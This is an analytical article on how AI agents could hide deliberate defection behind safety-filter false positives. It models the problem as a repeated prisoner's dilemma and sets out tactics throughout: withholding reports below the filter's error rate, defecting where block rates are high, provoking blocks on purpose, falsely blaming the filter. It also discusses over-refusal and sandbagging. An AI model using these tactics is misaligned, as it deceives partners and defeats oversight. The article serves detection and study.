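# Safety-filter errors as cover for deliberate defection by AI agents

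## How a safety filter's mistakes look to another agent

A safety filter is a classifier or rule that can stop an AI agent's output or action before it takes effect. An AI agent here means a program built around a language model that carries out tasks for someone, such as answering requests, running code, or dealing with other programs. Companies add filters because training does not always keep a model from producing something harmful. When a filter stops an output or action, this is called a block. The filter's decision is separate from the agent's own choice.

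Safety filters let some harmful outputs through and block some harmless ones. When a filter blocks a harmless message between two agents working together, the receiving agent often sees only that a message it expected did not arrive. It cannot tell whether a filter blocked the message or its partner chose not to send it. An agent could exploit this by occasionally withholding messages, no more often than filter errors might explain, and blaming the filter. The evidence that AI agents would do this is indirect and comes from game theory, experiments with people, and tests of AI agents in similar settings.

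### Filters, masks and thresholds

The output filter is the simplest case. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes one for the models it sells through its Azure cloud service. Classifiers check both the user's prompt and the model's reply for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and rate each at one of four severity levels, from "safe" to "high". Text rated "safe" always passes. If the classifiers find content at a level that the filter's settings rule out, the reply is not sent.

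An action mask removes forbidden actions from the agent's list of options before the agent chooses one. If it removes a cooperative action by mistake, the agent does something else or nothing. An output filter acts later, so its mistake is to discard a finished message. In both cases the partner doesn't receive the cooperation, and both count as blocks.

Experimenters can remove such failures from the record. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained small language models to play repeated games against each other. The models had to answer with one exact symbol per move. The experimenters treated any other output as an illegal action, penalized the player, and left the round out of both players' histories, so the other player never had to interpret a failed move. Outside the laboratory, nobody deletes the failed round, and the partner has to decide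 what the gap in its records means.

How often a filter errs depends on the threshold its developer sets. A classifier gives each text a score, and the filter stops everything that scores above the threshold. Suppose that harmless reports about computer viruses score from 0.2 to 0.8, and real attempts to build a virus score from 0.6 to 1. Because these ranges overlap, any threshold will miss some attempts, stop some harmless reports, or both. A threshold of 0.8 lets through every harmless report but misses the attempts that score between 0.6 and 0.8. Lowering it to 0.6 catches those attempts but also stops the harmless reports in the same range.

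The false-positive rate, written ε, is the share of harmless outputs that the filter blocks by mistake, and the developer can choose it to some extent. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper on filters for Anthropic's Claude models, reports testing many combinations of thresholds for the input and output classifiers and keeping the one that caught the most jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden help) while the false-positive rate stayed under set limits. These limits differed by test set. On WildChat, a collection of real chats, the limit was 5% for single questions, but for longer conversations it was half a percentage point above the rate of an unguarded system. So one filter can have different false-positive rates for different kinds of text.

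Developers can reduce the trade-off by adding a second check. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) presents a system in which a first classifier that uses little compute sends any exchange scoring above its threshold to a stronger classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the first classifier sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second, and the whole system refused 0.05%.

Some false positives are hard to foresee from the text alone. In *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering*, a post on Microsoft's website, a developer complains that the filter blocked a French instruction telling a chatbot to ask new users whether they preferred the formal or informal word for "you". The filter labelled the instruction "Sexual (medium)".

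### What arrives after a block

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a page for software developers, shows a full example of a blocked response. The software that called the model receives status code 200, the web's standard code for success, but the content is empty. A field named "stop_reason" holds the value "refusal", and another gives the policy area, here "cyber", with a sentence of explanation. The policy area can be null if the block fits no named category. Sometimes the classifier stops a reply partway through, and Anthropic tells developers to discard the fragment.

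Microsoft's service, by contrast, returns an error with code 400 if the filter flags the prompt. If the filter flags the reply, the response usually has no text and carries the marker "content_filter". If the service was sending the reply piece by piece, the reply breaks off where the filter flagged content.

A model can also decline on its own, and Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes this from the filter's intervention. The first two columns below follow Anthropic's account, except in the last row, which adds the case of an agent that withholds something without saying so. The third column is an inference about what a partner would see if the sender's software forwarded only the text.

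| What happened on the sender's side | What the sender's software receives | What the partner sees |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier stopped the output | Code 200 with the stop reason "refusal" | Nothing, or a fragment |
| The request failed an input check | An error with code 400 | Nothing |
| The model declined openly | Ordinary text | A polite refusal |
| The model left something out | Ordinary text | A message with a gap, or nothing |

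The sender's software can easily tell the first row from the last two, but the partner can't, because the markers go only to the software that called the model. That software may forward them, replace them with a stock phrase such as "I can't help with that", report a general error, or send nothing until the partner gives up waiting. Even the sender's operator can overlook a block. Anthropic points out that monitoring that counts only errors will miss refusals, because they arrive as successful responses.

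Communication protocols for agents do little to close the gap. Agent2Agent (A2A) is a widely known open standard for agents from different makers. An early version of Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists as one of its goals letting agents work together without access to each other's internal state. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the partner instead sees a card listing the other agent's abilities, a task number, and the states the task passes through.

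Google Cloud's *REST Resource* page for A2A tasks lists the task states. "Failed" means that the task ended with an error. "Rejected" means that the agent decided not to perform the task, possibly after finding that it "can't or won't proceed". "Rejected" therefore covers both inability and unwillingness, which the partner needs to tell apart. The list has no state for a filter block. The sender could use a status's free-text message to claim that a filter caused the failure and nobody chose it, but the partner can't check that excuse from the task's state.

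A blocked request can still get an answer, because Anthropic lets developers send it on to another Claude model. The response then names the model that answered. This fallback reduces the number of blocks that a partner notices, but it also adds another kind of failure, a weaker answer than usual, which an agent could produce on purpose.

### Two companies and a game

A bank and a web-hosting company might have agents that exchange security data every morning. Each agent sends the other a report on the attacks its own company saw the day before, with the addresses they came from, the flaws they used, and fragments of hostile code. Each company benefits from the other's report, but sending its own has a downside, because it reveals where the company's defences failed.

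Reports of this kind are likely to trip a filter, because a good description of an attack resembles an attack. Anthropic says that harmless security work can trigger its "cyber" category, and does not list it among the three categories in which, as of September 2026, it measures few false positives. It also warns customers with approved access for security work that classifiers may still block some permitted tasks. So on some mornings the filter blocks an honest report from the bank's agent.

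The standard model for such an exchange is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose, at the same time and round after round, whether to cooperate or to defect. To defect is to choose an act that gains at the partner's expense, and here it means holding back the report. The usual payoffs in one round are these, with the bank's points first:

| | Host cooperates | Host defects |
|---|---|---|
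| **Bank cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Bank defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs are T = 5, the temptation to defect against a cooperator; R = 3, the reward for mutual cooperation; P = 1, the punishment for mutual defection; and S = 0, the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating with a defector. In a single round, defecting scores more whatever the other player does, since 5 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. But if both players defect, each gets 1 point instead of the 3 they would get by both cooperating. Players who take turns exploiting each other average 2.5 points per round, which is also less than they would get from mutual cooperation.

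Repetition gives both sides a reason to cooperate. If the bank defects against a cooperating host, it gains 2 points once, but it loses at least 2 points on every later morning if the host then stops cooperating for good. This threat works only if the host responds to defection, and a host that responds to every missing report will also punish the filter's mistakes. Strategies such as tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, differ in how they handle this tradeoff.

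The payoffs are the same whether the filter blocks a report or an agent withholds it on purpose. When the filter blocks the bank's report and the host's report arrives as usual, the bank gets 5 points and the host gets 0. The host cannot tell from its own losses whether the filter or the bank was responsible.

### Noise that runs one way

In game theory, noise is anything that makes a move differ, or appear to differ, from what the player intended. An execution error changes the act itself, as when the bank means to send a report but none goes out. A perception error changes only how the other side interprets the act, as when the bank sends the report but the host takes it for missing or worthless.

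The filter on the bank's outgoing messages causes execution errors by blocking messages the bank meant to send. The host knows it received nothing, but it can't see why. Both companies can therefore agree on what happened and still disagree about motives, so the bank's agent could deliberately withhold a message and blame the filter.

A filter at the receiving end can produce something closer to a perception error. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the classifiers on some of its models check everything the model reads, including files and material from connected services. The bank's report could therefore reach the host and set off the host's own filter. The bank's records would show a delivery, but the host's agent would not have the report to work with, so the two sides would also disagree about what had happened.

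Most models of the repeated game use noise that affects cooperation and defection more evenly. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) had two language models, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write whole strategies for the game, with the same payoffs as above and 1,000 rounds per match. In the noisy matches, each move had a 10% chance of flipping, whether from cooperation to defection or the reverse. Willis and colleagues describe these flips as execution mistakes.

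A safety filter hardly ever turns defection into cooperation. If the bank's agent withholds its report, the filter has nothing to block and no report to put in its place. If the agent defects more actively, say by sending a report that hides malicious code, the filter may catch it, but the host then receives no report at all. There are exceptions in unusual set-ups. A second model that takes over after a block might write the honest report that the first one would not, and a mask might happen to remove every option except the cooperative one. In other set-ups, filter noise can turn cooperation into failure but not the reverse.

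This changes what the host can learn from a single morning. Under 10% symmetric flips, a player who never tries to cooperate still appears to do so in one round out of ten, but under one-sided noise that player never appears to cooperate. A full and honest report is then good evidence that the bank's agent chose to cooperate that day, provided the host can recognise a full report. A missing report could mean either that the agent chose to defect or that the filter made a mistake.

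### How often the partner sees a failure

The failure rate q is the share of occasions on which the partner sees no cooperation, whatever the cause. It depends on the filter's false-positive rate ε and the deliberate rate δ, which is the share of occasions on which the agent chooses to defect although the filter would have let it cooperate.

A report reaches the host only if two things go right. The filter must let it through, which happens with probability 1 − ε, and on those occasions the agent must choose to send it, which happens with probability 1 − δ. The share of mornings with a report is the product of the two, and q is the rest:

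q = 1 − (1 − ε)(1 − δ) = ε + (1 − ε)δ

The second form splits the failures by cause. The filter contributes ε, and the agent contributes (1 − ε)δ. The agent's part is slightly smaller than δ because on some mornings the filter would have stopped the report anyway, and holding it back then makes no difference to the host.

Let ε and δ both be 5%. Then q = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0975, or 9.75%. Over 1,000 mornings, the filter causes 50 missing reports on average, as it would if the agent always tried to cooperate. The agent chooses to spoil 5% of the other 950 mornings, which is 47.5. The host therefore misses 97.5 reports in all, slightly under half of them by the agent's choice.

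The 5% for ε is a round number chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. It matches the highest limit that *Constitutional Classifiers* set for any test set, and it is a hundred times the share of ordinary traffic that the newer system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* refused. With ε at 0.05% and δ still at 5%, the host would miss about a hundred times as many reports as the filter could account for, and blaming the filter would soon stop being plausible. An agent can hide defection behind the filter's errors only if the filter errs fairly often or the partner believes that it does.

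The formula gives a long-run average, but in practice blocks probably come in clusters. Anthropic tells developers that sending a refused request to the same model again usually brings another refusal, and that refusals will continue in a conversation until they remove or rephrase the part that caused the first one. An honest agent with a faulty filter may therefore miss several mornings in a row, which looks to its partner much like a decision to stop cooperating. Over a month of 20 working mornings, at the rates in the example, the host should expect one missing report from an honest bank and about two from a bank that cheats.

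## What counts as defecting under cover of the filter

In the example, the cheating bank's reports go missing in two ways. The filter blocks one in twenty, and the bank's agent holds back one in twenty of the rest. An agent defects under cover of the filter when it withholds cooperation like this and five conditions hold:

1. The agent could have cooperated on that occasion, and the filter would have let it.
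2. The agent, or the company it works for, gains at the partner's expense by not cooperating.
3. The filter really does block harmless outputs from time to time.
4. The partner cannot see what caused a particular failure.
5. The agent defects rarely enough for the filter's errors to explain the failures.

The agent may offer the filter as an excuse, but saying nothing works just as well if the host already knows that the filter makes mistakes.

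### Why the definition needs each condition

If the bank's agent can't write the report, or the filter would have stopped it anyway, the host loses a report but nobody has cheated. Experimenters can show that a model is able to do a task by giving it the same task when it has no reason to fail. *Propensities Please* (2026) does this in a test for sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. The model first answers data-analysis questions without further context. Later it gets only the questions it answered correctly, and learns that models that score too high will undergo a treatment that damages their abilities. Similarly, a bank's agent that writes a good report for a test recipient has shown that it can write one for the host.

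The condition about gain matters because a broken promise can be harmless. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five AI agents played ten rounds of various games. In each round, every agent announced a move to the others and then made its actual move. One game was the Diner's Dilemma, where players split a restaurant bill equally and so have a reason to order the expensive dish. Llama-4-Maverick agents broke their announcements 98.4% of the time, but by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one. They averaged 2.99 points each, compared with 2 points each when everyone orders the expensive dish. GPT-5.2 agents broke their announcements almost as often but ordered the expensive dish, so a count of broken promises would barely distinguish the two groups.

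Without real blocks, the excuse is a lie that the filter's records would disprove. The need for real blocks is the least certain of the conditions, since a host that wrongly believes the filter errs often might accept the excuse anyway. But real blocks give better cover, because the bank can point to genuine ones on other mornings. The cover also depends on the host not seeing why a report is missing. If the bank's software reliably passed on a marker with every genuine block, a morning with neither a report nor a marker would suggest that the agent had withheld the report.

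The limit on the agent's rate resembles a problem that psychologists face with patients who may be faking an impairment. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) describes their method, the symptom validity test, in which the patient must choose between given answers. A patient who really can't answer will score about as well as a random guesser, so one who scores far below that must know the right answers and be avoiding them. A faker who guesses at random would pass. For the bank, the filter's false-positive rate is the equivalent of the random guesser's score, because it is the rate of failures that nobody chose. An agent whose reports go missing far more often than that reveals its defection, but one that stays close to the rate may not.

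### Cases that look the same to the host

The simplest case is a genuine block, for which the people who built and configured the filter are responsible. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues ran several AI agents on private chat servers for two weeks. One agent, Quinn, used Kimi K2.5, a model hosted by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. When a researcher asked about the jailing of the Hong Kong newspaper owner Jimmy Lai, Quinn's visible reasoning began to list facts for an answer, then broke off with "An unknown error occurred". Shapira and colleagues attribute the error to the provider's interface because it recurred on politically sensitive topics. The unfinished draft is evidence that Quinn did not defect, though a partner that received only the error would not see it. An agent that meant to withhold an answer would have little reason to start writing one.

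A model may also refuse a harmless request without any filter. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) measured such refusals when prompts asked models to answer as people of various backgrounds. On average, the models wrongly refused 14.68% of requests to judge whether a text was offensive, but only 1.37% of requests to judge whether one sentence followed from another. Individual models ranged from 0% to 87.36% on the offensiveness task. So on a sensitive subject, a model's own caution could block more reports to the host than a filter that errs 5% of the time. A model may also be too strict about rules. *Blind Refusal* (2026) describes models that, without judging whether a rule deserves obedience, refuse to help people get around it. A bank's agent might similarly hold back reports because of an outdated secrecy policy. The developer who trained the model and the operator who chose to use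 it are both responsible for its caution. If a model is over-cautious, whether it withholds a report should depend on the report's subject, and it should keep withholding such reports even when doing so hurts the bank too.

The reasons models give for refusing are a poor guide to the cause. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models. Of the refusals, 70% appealed to ethics, 23% gave no reason, 6% blamed rules or policies imposed on the model, and 1% claimed the model was unable to help. In a further 2% of all responses, an error showed that a filter had blocked the request, and Li and colleagues excluded these from the analysis. Blaming the filter is similar to blaming policy, because both put the responsibility outside the model. Models rarely blamed policy in the experiment, but the requests were harmful and the models had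 nothing to gain by shifting the blame, so the figures may not apply to an agent explaining why it failed to send a harmless report.

Developers sometimes train models to be vague about their reasons. *SpecEval* (2025) quotes a guideline for OpenAI's models that a refusal should usually be a short apology and a statement such as "I can't help with that", with no commentary about the assistant, so "I can't" may indicate unwillingness rather than inability. *Refusal Steering* (2025) lists "feigned ignorance" as a type of refusal, in which a model avoids a topic by pretending not to know well-established facts. In an example from *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), the model declines by saying that it has no access to actual data on people. A model can learn such phrases in training and use them without aiming to exploit a partner.

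An agent might also claim that the filter blocked a report when no filter fired. This often accompanies defection under cover, but either can occur without the other. An agent that forgot the report might blame the filter to avoid embarrassment, and one that withheld it on purpose might say nothing. Both the agent and the company that speaks through it are responsible for the false claim. A filter log with no block at that time would show that the claim was false. Research on failed tools (the programs and data sources that an agent calls on) mostly concerns the opposite lie, in which an agent hides a real failure. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that agents made up results in only 11% to 15% of cases after a tool clearly denied them access. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) likewise concludes that agents report a failure honestly when they are told about it. These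 results suggest that an honest agent would probably admit to a block it knew about, but they don't show how often agents invent one.

In a self-triggered block, the bank's agent words its report so that the filter will stop it, for instance by pasting in a long piece of hostile code that the host doesn't need. The block is real, but the agent is responsible because the filter would have passed an ordinary version. Such a block counts towards the deliberate rate δ and can meet all five conditions. It needs a separate name because it is harder to expose. The log would reveal simple withholding, but here it supports the agent's story. Evidence would have to come from comparing the wording of the blocked report with that of reports the agent writes when the bank wants them delivered. The later discussion of checking causes covers how easily an agent can provoke a filter.

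Finally, an honest agent may have a dishonest operator. Suppose the bank finds missing reports convenient and sets a stricter threshold on outgoing messages. If the filter then blocks 9.75% of honest reports, the host loses the same number of reports as it would to the hidden defector in the example, even though δ is zero. The bank's managers are responsible, and the evidence is in the history of the filter's settings and a comparison with other companies that use the same filter.

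Outsiders can sometimes detect a change of this kind. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, submitted the same encyclopedia texts to several systems every two weeks. The systems refused or flagged between 1.2% and 3.9% of the texts, and some of these rates changed without announcement. For example, GPT-4.1's refusals of material about Israel rose substantially in August 2025. The tests could not establish why the rates changed.

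### What "deliberate" can mean for a language model

It isn't obvious what choosing to defect means for a language model, but it might mean acting on a plan. In the games where agents broke their announcements most often, Shi and colleagues found that the agent had already written the deviation in its private plan in more than 90% of cases. But in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where everyone loses unless one player makes a sacrifice, only 4.5% of GPT-5.2's broken announcements followed a plan to break them.

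Shi and colleagues caution that a private plan is text generated by the model and may not reflect the process behind the action. They also asked for a plan in every round of their experiment, whereas the bank's agent may never write one. A note reading "skip today's report, they will blame the filter" would be fairly clear evidence of deliberate defection, but the absence of such a note is only weak evidence of innocence.

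Another approach defines intent by what the agent responds to, so observers can test for it without reading the agent's thoughts. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes such a definition. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would no longer have reason to prefer its action once another action was guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. If Alice would stop watering her plants once they were certain to grow anyway, she waters them to make them grow. In another example, a user told GPT-4 that he might be having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, and the model told him to call for emergency help. When he added that an ambulance was already on its way, it advised him on the aspirin. By this definition, GPT-4 intended to get him help. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) builds benchmarks for language models on the same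 idea.

An agent can also have a trained tendency that involves no plan. Ward and colleagues discuss an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the far right of the level. The agent seemed to be going after the coin, but when experimenters placed the coin in front of it, it ignored the coin and ran to the end. Training could similarly give the bank's agent a habit of dropping awkward reports if it rewarded the agent for protecting the bank's secrets and never penalized missing reports, because the trainers blamed the filter for them.

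If an agent with such a habit drops the same reports whether or not the host can see the cause, its behaviour is closer to over-caution, and the trainers are responsible. If it drops them only when the cause is hidden, the host faces the same problem as with an agent that planned to drop them. Sensitivity to incentives is therefore the most useful meaning of "deliberate" here, because it covers both planned and unplanned exploitation and excludes failures unrelated to gain.

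### Can anyone know what an agent intended?

A sceptic will object that all this reads too much into a machine's behaviour. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) makes this case about research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that an AI's developers don't want. It compares the research to claims from the 1960s and 1970s that apes had learned language, and argues that many of the findings rest on anecdotes or lack control conditions. For example, one study of AI chess players counted some unexpected moves as attempts to hack the game, although the model may just have played badly. Any model will sometimes fall short of perfect behaviour through randomness alone. A missing report is even weaker evidence of intent than an odd chess move, because a known fault in the filter produces the same result.

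This is a good argument against inferring intent from a few suspicious cases, but it doesn't rule out a controlled test. An experimenter could repeatedly give the bank's agent the same harmless reports to send, changing only whether withholding them benefits the bank and whether the host can see the cause of a failure. The table shows the expected share of missing reports for three imaginary agents. The filter blocks 5% of reports in every condition. The over-cautious agent also refuses 5% of the reports that would have passed, and the hidden defector withholds 5% of those reports when it has both a motive and cover.

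| | Withholding pays, cause hidden | Withholding pays, cause visible | Withholding gains nothing, cause hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Honest agent** | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| **Over-cautious agent** | 9.75% | 9.75% | 9.75% |
| **Hidden defector** | 9.75% | 5% | 5% |

In the first column, the hidden defector looks the same as the over-cautious agent. The other two columns distinguish them, because the defector's extra failures disappear when it loses either the motive or the cover. Detecting such small differences requires several hundred trials per condition, which a laboratory could run.

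The test can mislead because a change to the prompt may alter more than the incentive. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that he already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Their definition, taken literally, implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. A simpler explanation is that the word "C-4" alerted the model to what it was translating. Telling the bank's agent that the host can see every block might likewise alert it that it is being tested.

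Results may not carry over to other settings either. In the experiments of Shi and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 broke none of its announcements in one game and 61.9% of them in another. An agent that passes the test with security reports might still defect when it exchanges something else. None of these studies ran the comparison with a safety filter, so the table shows what a test could find, not observed behavior.

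### What one missing report reveals

The host can't run such experiments on its partner. It knows that a report is missing, and it has some prior idea of how trustworthy the bank's agent is. From these it can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to work out how much its suspicion should rise.

Suppose the host initially sees a 10% chance that its partner is the hidden defector from the example and a 90% chance that it is honest. Over 10,000 mornings with such partners, 1,000 would involve hidden defectors and 9,000 would involve honest agents. The filter blocks 5% of the honest agents' reports, or 450. The defectors add the 97.5 missing reports calculated earlier, 47.5 of them by choice, for a total of 547.5. After one missing report, the host should put the chance that its partner is a hidden defector at 97.5/547.5, or about 18%. The chance that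 the agent chose this particular failure is 47.5/547.5, or about 9%.

If π is the host's prior suspicion, the general formula for the second figure is:

P(chosen | report missing) = π(1 − ε)δ / [ε + π(1 − ε)δ]

A failure is plausibly deniable as long as this probability stays below the level at which the partner would act on its suspicion. The next table shows how the result depends on the filter's error rate and the prior, with δ fixed at 5%.

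| Filter's false-positive rate | Prior suspicion | Partner is a hidden defector | This failure was chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 18% | 9% |
| 5% | 50% | 66% | 32% |
| 5% | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| 0.05% | 10% | 92% | 91% |

In the third row, the host is certain that its partner cheats, but the filter is still slightly more likely than the agent to have caused any given failure. The bank could therefore deny each separate case even if it could no longer deny cheating in general. In the last row, the filter hardly ever errs, so a single missing report makes the host almost certain that its partner cheated.

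The relevant error rate is the filter's rate for the kind of report that went missing. If the filter blocks 20% of reports that contain hostile code, the chance that the agent deliberately withheld a missing one is only about 2%, given the original 10% suspicion. An agent that defects only when its report contains hostile code therefore gets better cover without giving anything up. An excuse doesn't change the calculation if honest and dishonest agents are equally likely to offer one.

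If the host acts only when a failure is more likely deliberate than not, the agent has a lot of cover for any single failure. With a 10% prior and a 5% error rate, it could withhold about 53% of the reports that the filter would pass before a single missing report was more likely deliberate than not. The host's ability to count failures over many mornings limits the agent.

*Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (Mahadew and Shock, 2026) derives a similar rule for the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs, but its noise can flip a move either way. After one apparent defection, a player should blame noise only if it previously put the chance that its partner meant to cooperate above 1 − ε, which is 95% when ε is 5%. For a filter that only blocks, the threshold becomes 1/(1 + ε), or about 95.2%. The host in the example starts well above this, at 99.5%, because it thinks that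 only one partner in ten is a defector and that even a defector withholds only one report in twenty.

For longer runs of play, Mahadew and Shock mainly compare a partner who always intends to cooperate with a hostile one, whose moves would look like defections 95% of the time at this noise level. The hidden defector fails to deliver on 9.75% of mornings, so it looks much more like the cooperative partner. A host choosing between these two explanations would usually forgive it, and the bank would earn 5 points instead of 3 each time the agent deliberately withheld a report from a cooperating host.

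## Which forgiving strategies can be exploited

A host that punished every missing report would never give the bank those extra points, but it would soon lose the bank's cooperation. For example, suppose both companies' agents play tit-for-tat, cooperating on the first morning and then copying the partner's last move. Neither ever cheats, but each has a filter that blocks 5% of its reports. When a filter blocks the bank's report, the host withholds its own the next morning. The bank did receive a report, so it sends one. The following morning the roles swap, and the agents keep alternating until a filter blocks the only report sent that morning. Now neither has received anything, so both withhold, and they do so forever because a filter can't turn a withheld report into a sent one.

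On average this takes about 30 mornings, roughly 10 before the first block and 20 of taking turns. After that, each company gets 1 point a morning instead of 3. Noise that flips moves both ways does less damage, because accidental cooperation can end a run of retaliation. With such noise, two tit-for-tat players spend a quarter of their time in each of the four outcomes and average 2.25 points. Even so, Au and Nau (2006) report in *Accident or Intention* that tit-for-tat came only 33rd of 165 programs in a 2005 tournament where 10% of moves flipped at random.

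The host therefore has to forgive some failures, and a hidden defector might exploit the forgiveness meant for filter errors. Whether it can depends on how the host decides which failures to forgive.

### Forgiving at random

A host playing generous tit-for-tat cooperates after every report that arrives. After a missing report, it still cooperates with a fixed probability g, regardless of why the report is missing. Per Molander worked out in 1985 how high g can safely be, which depends on what the bank could gain by cheating. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund took up the strategy in 1992.

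Leave the filters aside for a moment. If the bank withholds one report and then goes back to cooperating, it gets T = 5 instead of R = 3, a gain of 2 points. The next morning the host withholds with probability 1 − g, and the bank then gets S = 0 instead of 3. The expected loss is 3(1 − g), which outweighs the gain as long as g is below 1/3. If the bank withholds every report, the host forgives it with probability g each morning, and the bank averages 5g + (1 − g) = 1 + 4g. This stays below 3 as long as g is below 1/2. Withholding every other report brings (5 + 3g)/2 on average, which again beats 3 only if g is above 1/3, and any longer pattern combines these pieces. The highest safe level of generosity is therefore:

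g = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)} = min{1/3, 1/2} = 1/3

This changes very little if each side has a filter that blocks 5% of its reports. Withholding still gains the bank 2 points on most mornings, but only 1 on the 5% of mornings when the host's own report fails, so the average gain is 1.95. When punished, the bank loses 3 points if its next report gets through and 4 if the filter blocks it, or 3.05 on average. The punishment matters only on the 95% of mornings when the host's filter would have let a report through. The expected loss is therefore 0.95 × 3.05 × (1 − g), or about 2.90(1 − g), which exceeds 1.95 when g is below about 0.327. With filters that block 20% of reports, the limit would still be 0.297.

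A host that forgives 30% of failures at random is safe from the hidden defector, because each report the bank withholds lowers the bank's own total by about 0.08 points. The host doesn't need to know what caused any failure, and needs only a rough idea of how often the filter errs. Keeping δ low doesn't help the bank, because the host responds to each failure separately and sets no threshold for the bank to stay under.

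Honest partners pay for this protection, since the host also punishes 70% of the filter's mistakes. If both sides play generous tit-for-tat, the share of mornings on which each delivers a report settles at

(1 − ε)g / [1 − (1 − ε)(1 − g)]

With an error rate of ε = 5% and a forgiveness probability of g = 1/3, about 86% of reports arrive, compared with 95% when both agents forgive everything. The proportional loss in points is smaller, from 2.95 to about 2.85 a morning, because a company that withholds a report as punishment still receives its partner's. If g falls to 10%, only 66% of reports arrive.

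The limit on g also holds only if the bank values future payoffs enough. If there were a one in eight chance each morning that the exchange would end, the limit would fall from 0.327 to 0.23. The limit also depends on payoffs that the host may not know. Without filters, raising the temptation T from 5 to 5.5 halves the limit from 1/3 to 1/6.

A more practical weakness is that some reports are more awkward to send than others. At g = 30%, the bank gains 1.95 points by withholding an ordinary report and loses 2.03 on average from the punishment. Withholding would become worthwhile if a report were only about 4% more awkward than usual. An agent that withholds only its most awkward reports could therefore gain even if the host's generosity is safe on average. The host can guard against this by lowering g, but it would then punish honest failures more.

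### Accepting the punishment

Contrite tit-for-tat ends feuds in another way. The host withholds after any failure by the bank that the host didn't provoke, whether accidental or deliberate. The bank accepts this and keeps sending reports. As soon as one arrives, both sides return to cooperation. If both fail on the same morning, neither punishes the other.

With a 5% filter error rate, two honest players using contrite tit-for-tat each deliver about 91% of their reports and average 2.90 points, both better than under generous tit-for-tat. Contrite tit-for-tat also deters cheating more strongly. A bank that withholds a report gains about 2 points, then loses about 3 while it waits to regain good standing, for a net loss of about 1.

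Au and Nau thought contrition was of little use in their tournament because a program couldn't tell whether noise had altered its own move. The bank's agent can tell when the filter blocks a report, because its software receives a marker. But contrition also requires both sides to agree on who failed first. If the host's own filter removes the bank's report on arrival, the bank believes it delivered the report and sees the host's punishment as an unprovoked failure. Each side then waits for the other to make amends, and cooperation stops. Contrition also loses its deterrent effect if the bank can avoid punishment by blaming the filter.

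### Forgiving what the filter could explain

Under both of these strategies, every failure brings a penalty or at least a risk of one. Other strategies excuse a failure when noise could plausibly explain it, which lets an agent pass off deliberate defection as noise.

Tit-for-two-tats, the simplest of these strategies, withholds cooperation only after two failures in a row, so a single block never starts a cycle of retaliation. But without noise, a partner that defects every other round alternates between 5 and 3 points, averaging 4 instead of the 3 it would get by always cooperating. Au and Nau recall that in Robert Axelrod's second computer tournament, a program called TESTER, which could defect on every other move, beat tit-for-two-tats this way.

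With 5% filters, the alternating bank would still average about 3.7 points, but more than half its reports would go missing, and a host that counted them would notice. The hidden defector with δ = 5% defects less often. Over 1,000 mornings, it earns about 72 points more than an honest bank would, and the host loses about 132. It fails twice in a row on fewer than 1% of mornings, so the host rarely punishes it.

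The table compares the strategies when both sides have 5% filters. The second column shows how much the bank's total changes if the bank withholds one report that the filter would have passed and then plays honestly again. The third shows how often reports arrive when both sides use the strategy and never cheat.

| Host's strategy | Value to the bank of withholding one report | Reports delivered between honest players |
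|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | −0.95 | 0% in the long run |
| Generous tit-for-tat, g = 10% | −0.66 | 66% |
| Generous tit-for-tat, g = 30% | −0.08 | 85% |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | −1.00 | 91% |
| Tit-for-two-tats | +1.66 | About 95% |

Tit-for-two-tats is the best strategy for two honest agents and the only one in the table that rewards cheating. Two agents using it would also eventually fall into permanent defection, but only after tens of thousands of mornings. The bank can do slightly better still by withholding only on the morning after a successful delivery, because then only a failure on the following morning can produce two failures in a row.

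Win-stay, lose-shift is forgiving in a different sense, because two players who have both failed will both try to cooperate again. The strategy repeats its last move after a good result (3 or 5 points) and switches after a bad one (0 or 1). Against a partner that always defects, the host therefore alternates between trying to cooperate and giving up. The partner gets 5 points when the host tries and 1 when it gives up, which averages 3, the same as honest cooperation, while the host averages 0.5. In simulations by Mahadew and Shock, learning agents fell into this cycle at every noise level above zero.

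### Trying to tell accident from intention

A more discriminating host could check whether a failure fits its partner's usual behaviour. Au and Nau's program, the Derived Belief Strategy, does this by learning rules about its partner, such as "after we both cooperate, it cooperates". It treats a rule as firm once the partner has followed it several times without exception. When the partner breaks a firm rule, the program keeps acting on the rule but starts counting violations. If the partner follows the rule the next time it applies, the count returns to zero. If the count passes a threshold, which was four in the most successful version, the program treats the change as real and learns new rules.

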